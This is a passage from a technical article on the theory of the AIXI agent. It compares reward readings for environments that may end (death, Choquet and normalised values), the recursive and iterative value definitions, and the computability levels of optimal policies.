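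The perilous environment does not meet this condition, because its only rewards are 1 and 2. In the worst case, the agent receives 1 at every step after the model's output ends, which is the same reward as the safe action gives. The expected weight of those steps is 2/3 under the risky policy, so that policy's Choquet value is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. This exceeds the safe policy's value of 1, so an agent that assumes the worst takes the risk.

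Solomonoff normalisation of the probabilities removes any chance of the environment ending. The risky action then always yields a reward of 2, so the policy has a third value, 2. The following table applies all three methods to the original rewards and to two shifted versions.

| Rewards for safe and risky actions | Safe policy | Risky policy, death reading | Risky policy, Choquet value | Risky policy, normalised |
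|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |

Of the three readings, only the death reading makes the preference depend on the shift. Whatever the shift, the risky policy's Choquet value exceeds the safe policy's by 1/3, and its normalised value exceeds the safe policy's by 1. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to the expectation under each distribution in the credal set, and so to the lowest expectation, which is the Choquet value. Majeed's conversion to the range from 0 to 1 is therefore valid for the Choquet value, provided the list of possible rewards shifts too.

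The list of possible rewards matters even if the environment never gives some of them. Adding an unused reward of 0 to the original list lowers the risky policy's Choquet value from 4/3 to 2/3 and makes the safe policy better. Under the ignorance reading, a designer must therefore decide how bad the unknown outcome could be, much as they must decide how bad death is under the death reading.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise instead. But if the endings are real, normalisation is dangerous because it makes the agent ignore every risk of death. The death reading gives a designer more freedom than the Choquet integral does. The designer can assign any utility to each history that ends, subject to the continuity condition described earlier, and some of these utilities do not correspond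 to a worst case over continuations.

### Recursive and iterative values

Even under the death reading, there are two ways to define the value of an endless stream of rewards. The standard definition multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it and adds up the results. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this the recursive value, because it satisfies the Bellman equation. Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI instead used the iterative value. This definition multiplies each history's total discounted reward up to step m by the probability that the history reaches step m, adds up the results over all such histories, and lets m go to infinity.

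The two definitions agree if interaction never ends. Otherwise, the iterative value counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this difference using an agent that dies after two steps. Under one of the definitions, the rewards from those steps do not count.

Leike and Hutter show that the iterative value can badly mislead an agent. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, followed by rewards of 0 forever. The recursive value is higher for the first action. The iterative value of the first action is 0, because no history continues after it, so an agent that maximises iterative value chooses the second. In the perilous environment with rewards of 1 and 2, the iterative value of always taking the risk is also 0 instead of 2/3, because the probability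 of surviving m steps is 2^(−m) and the total discounted reward never exceeds 2.

The recursive value therefore describes expected reward correctly when the environment can actually end. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether a real environment might end. They prefer the recursive value instead because it makes near-optimal policies easier to compute.

### Levels of computability

AIXI is uncomputable on either definition, but there are degrees of uncomputability. Mathematicians classify them with the arithmetical hierarchy, whose relevant levels are as follows:

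- Δ₁: a program can compute the answer.
- Δ₂, or limit computable: a program produces a sequence of guesses that eventually converges to the answer, but nobody can tell in general when a guess is close enough.
- Δ₃: a program could do the same if it had access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that decides whether any ordinary program halts.
- Δ₄: a program would need a stronger oracle, which decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt.

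Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it could not guide practical research. They prove the following upper limits on the difficulty of finding a policy, for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
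| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, either value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with discounting, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with discounting, iterative value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Accepting an ε-optimal policy lowers the level by one in every row, because the agent no longer has to recognise ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, more precise estimates will never separate them or show that they are equal. An agent that tolerates a small loss can stop once its estimates are precise enough to keep the loss per action below (1−γ)ε.

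For a known, computable environment that never ends, as in Majeed's framework, the agent can obtain such estimates by planning up to a sufficiently distant effective horizon. It can also do this in an environment that may end, if the probabilities of ending are computable. For example, adding a death percept to the perilous environment produces a computable environment that never ends and gives every policy the same value as before.

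If an agent cannot compute how likely its environment is to end, it may be unable to compute the best action. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which the observations encode a number n. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives a reward of 1 forever if the n-th program halts. If the program never halts, the environment waits for it forever and gives no further percept. The best action therefore reveals whether the program halts.

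They give this environment a weight of 1/2 in AIXI's prior and the usual mixture a weight of 1/8. The right action is then better by at least 1/8, whatever the usual mixture predicts, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum has to solve the halting problem. This proof applies to AIXI with a fixed lifetime and a specially chosen prior, and a similar one applies to the recursive value with discounting. For the iterative value with discounting, even ε-optimal policies are not limit computable under another such prior.

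No choice of prior makes exactly optimal AIXI computable. As in the earlier argument against computable policies, if AIXI were computable, the class would contain an environment that simulates it and gives a reward of 0 until the agent deviates from AIXI's behaviour, and 1 forever afterwards. In this environment, AIXI's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate, so the normalised value it expects tends to 0. Suppose the environment has a prior weight of 0.001. The environment's predictions are always correct, so its weight never falls, and deviating is always worth at least 0.001. Once AIXI expects less than that from its usual behaviour, deviating is better, which contradicts the assumption that its usual behaviour is optimal.

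### Why non-negative rewards help

The recursive value is easier to compute than the iterative value because it can be approximated from below when rewards are non-negative. Looking one step further ahead can only add to the expected reward, and running the environment's program for longer can only raise the known probability of each percept, so neither lowers the estimate. To find the value after a given history, one must divide by the probability of that history, which can also be approximated from below. The quotient may rise and fall as the two approximations improve, but it converges, so the value is limit computable. With the iterative value, a longer horizon can lower the estimate, because it removes the rewards of histories that end before that horizon is reached.

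Negative rewards can also prevent the recursive value from being approximated from below. Suppose a program has printed a percept with a discounted reward of 0.5 and has then run for a million steps without printing another. If it never prints another, the return is 0.5. If it eventually prints one more, with a discounted reward of −0.5, the return is 0. So 0.5 is not a guaranteed lower bound on the return, however long the program has run without printing.

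Wyeth and Hutter prove a more general result for the Choquet value. If the utility function on endless histories is non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities of the histories are lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value is lower semicomputable. The best Choquet value that any policy can achieve in a lower semicomputable environment is also lower semicomputable. The Choquet value starts from the utility of the worst possible continuation, which never falls because each new percept can only rule out continuations.

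When the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the standard value equals the Choquet value, so it can also be approximated from below. The 0 is needed only to make the two values equal. In the perilous environment with rewards of 1 and 2, the standard value can still be approximated from below, because adding an unused reward of 0 to the list does not change the standard value.

Under the death reading, adding a constant to make negative rewards non-negative can change which policy is best. The shift does not have this effect under the ignorance reading. A designer can then add the constant, approximate the Choquet value from below, and subtract the constant's total contribution.

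Approximating values from below is still not enough to identify the best action. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 0.4 and 0.3 after a billion steps of computation. The true value of the second action may be 0.9, if the programs that reward that action are slow to print their percepts. The agent can act on its current estimates, but it cannot know whether more computation would change its choice.
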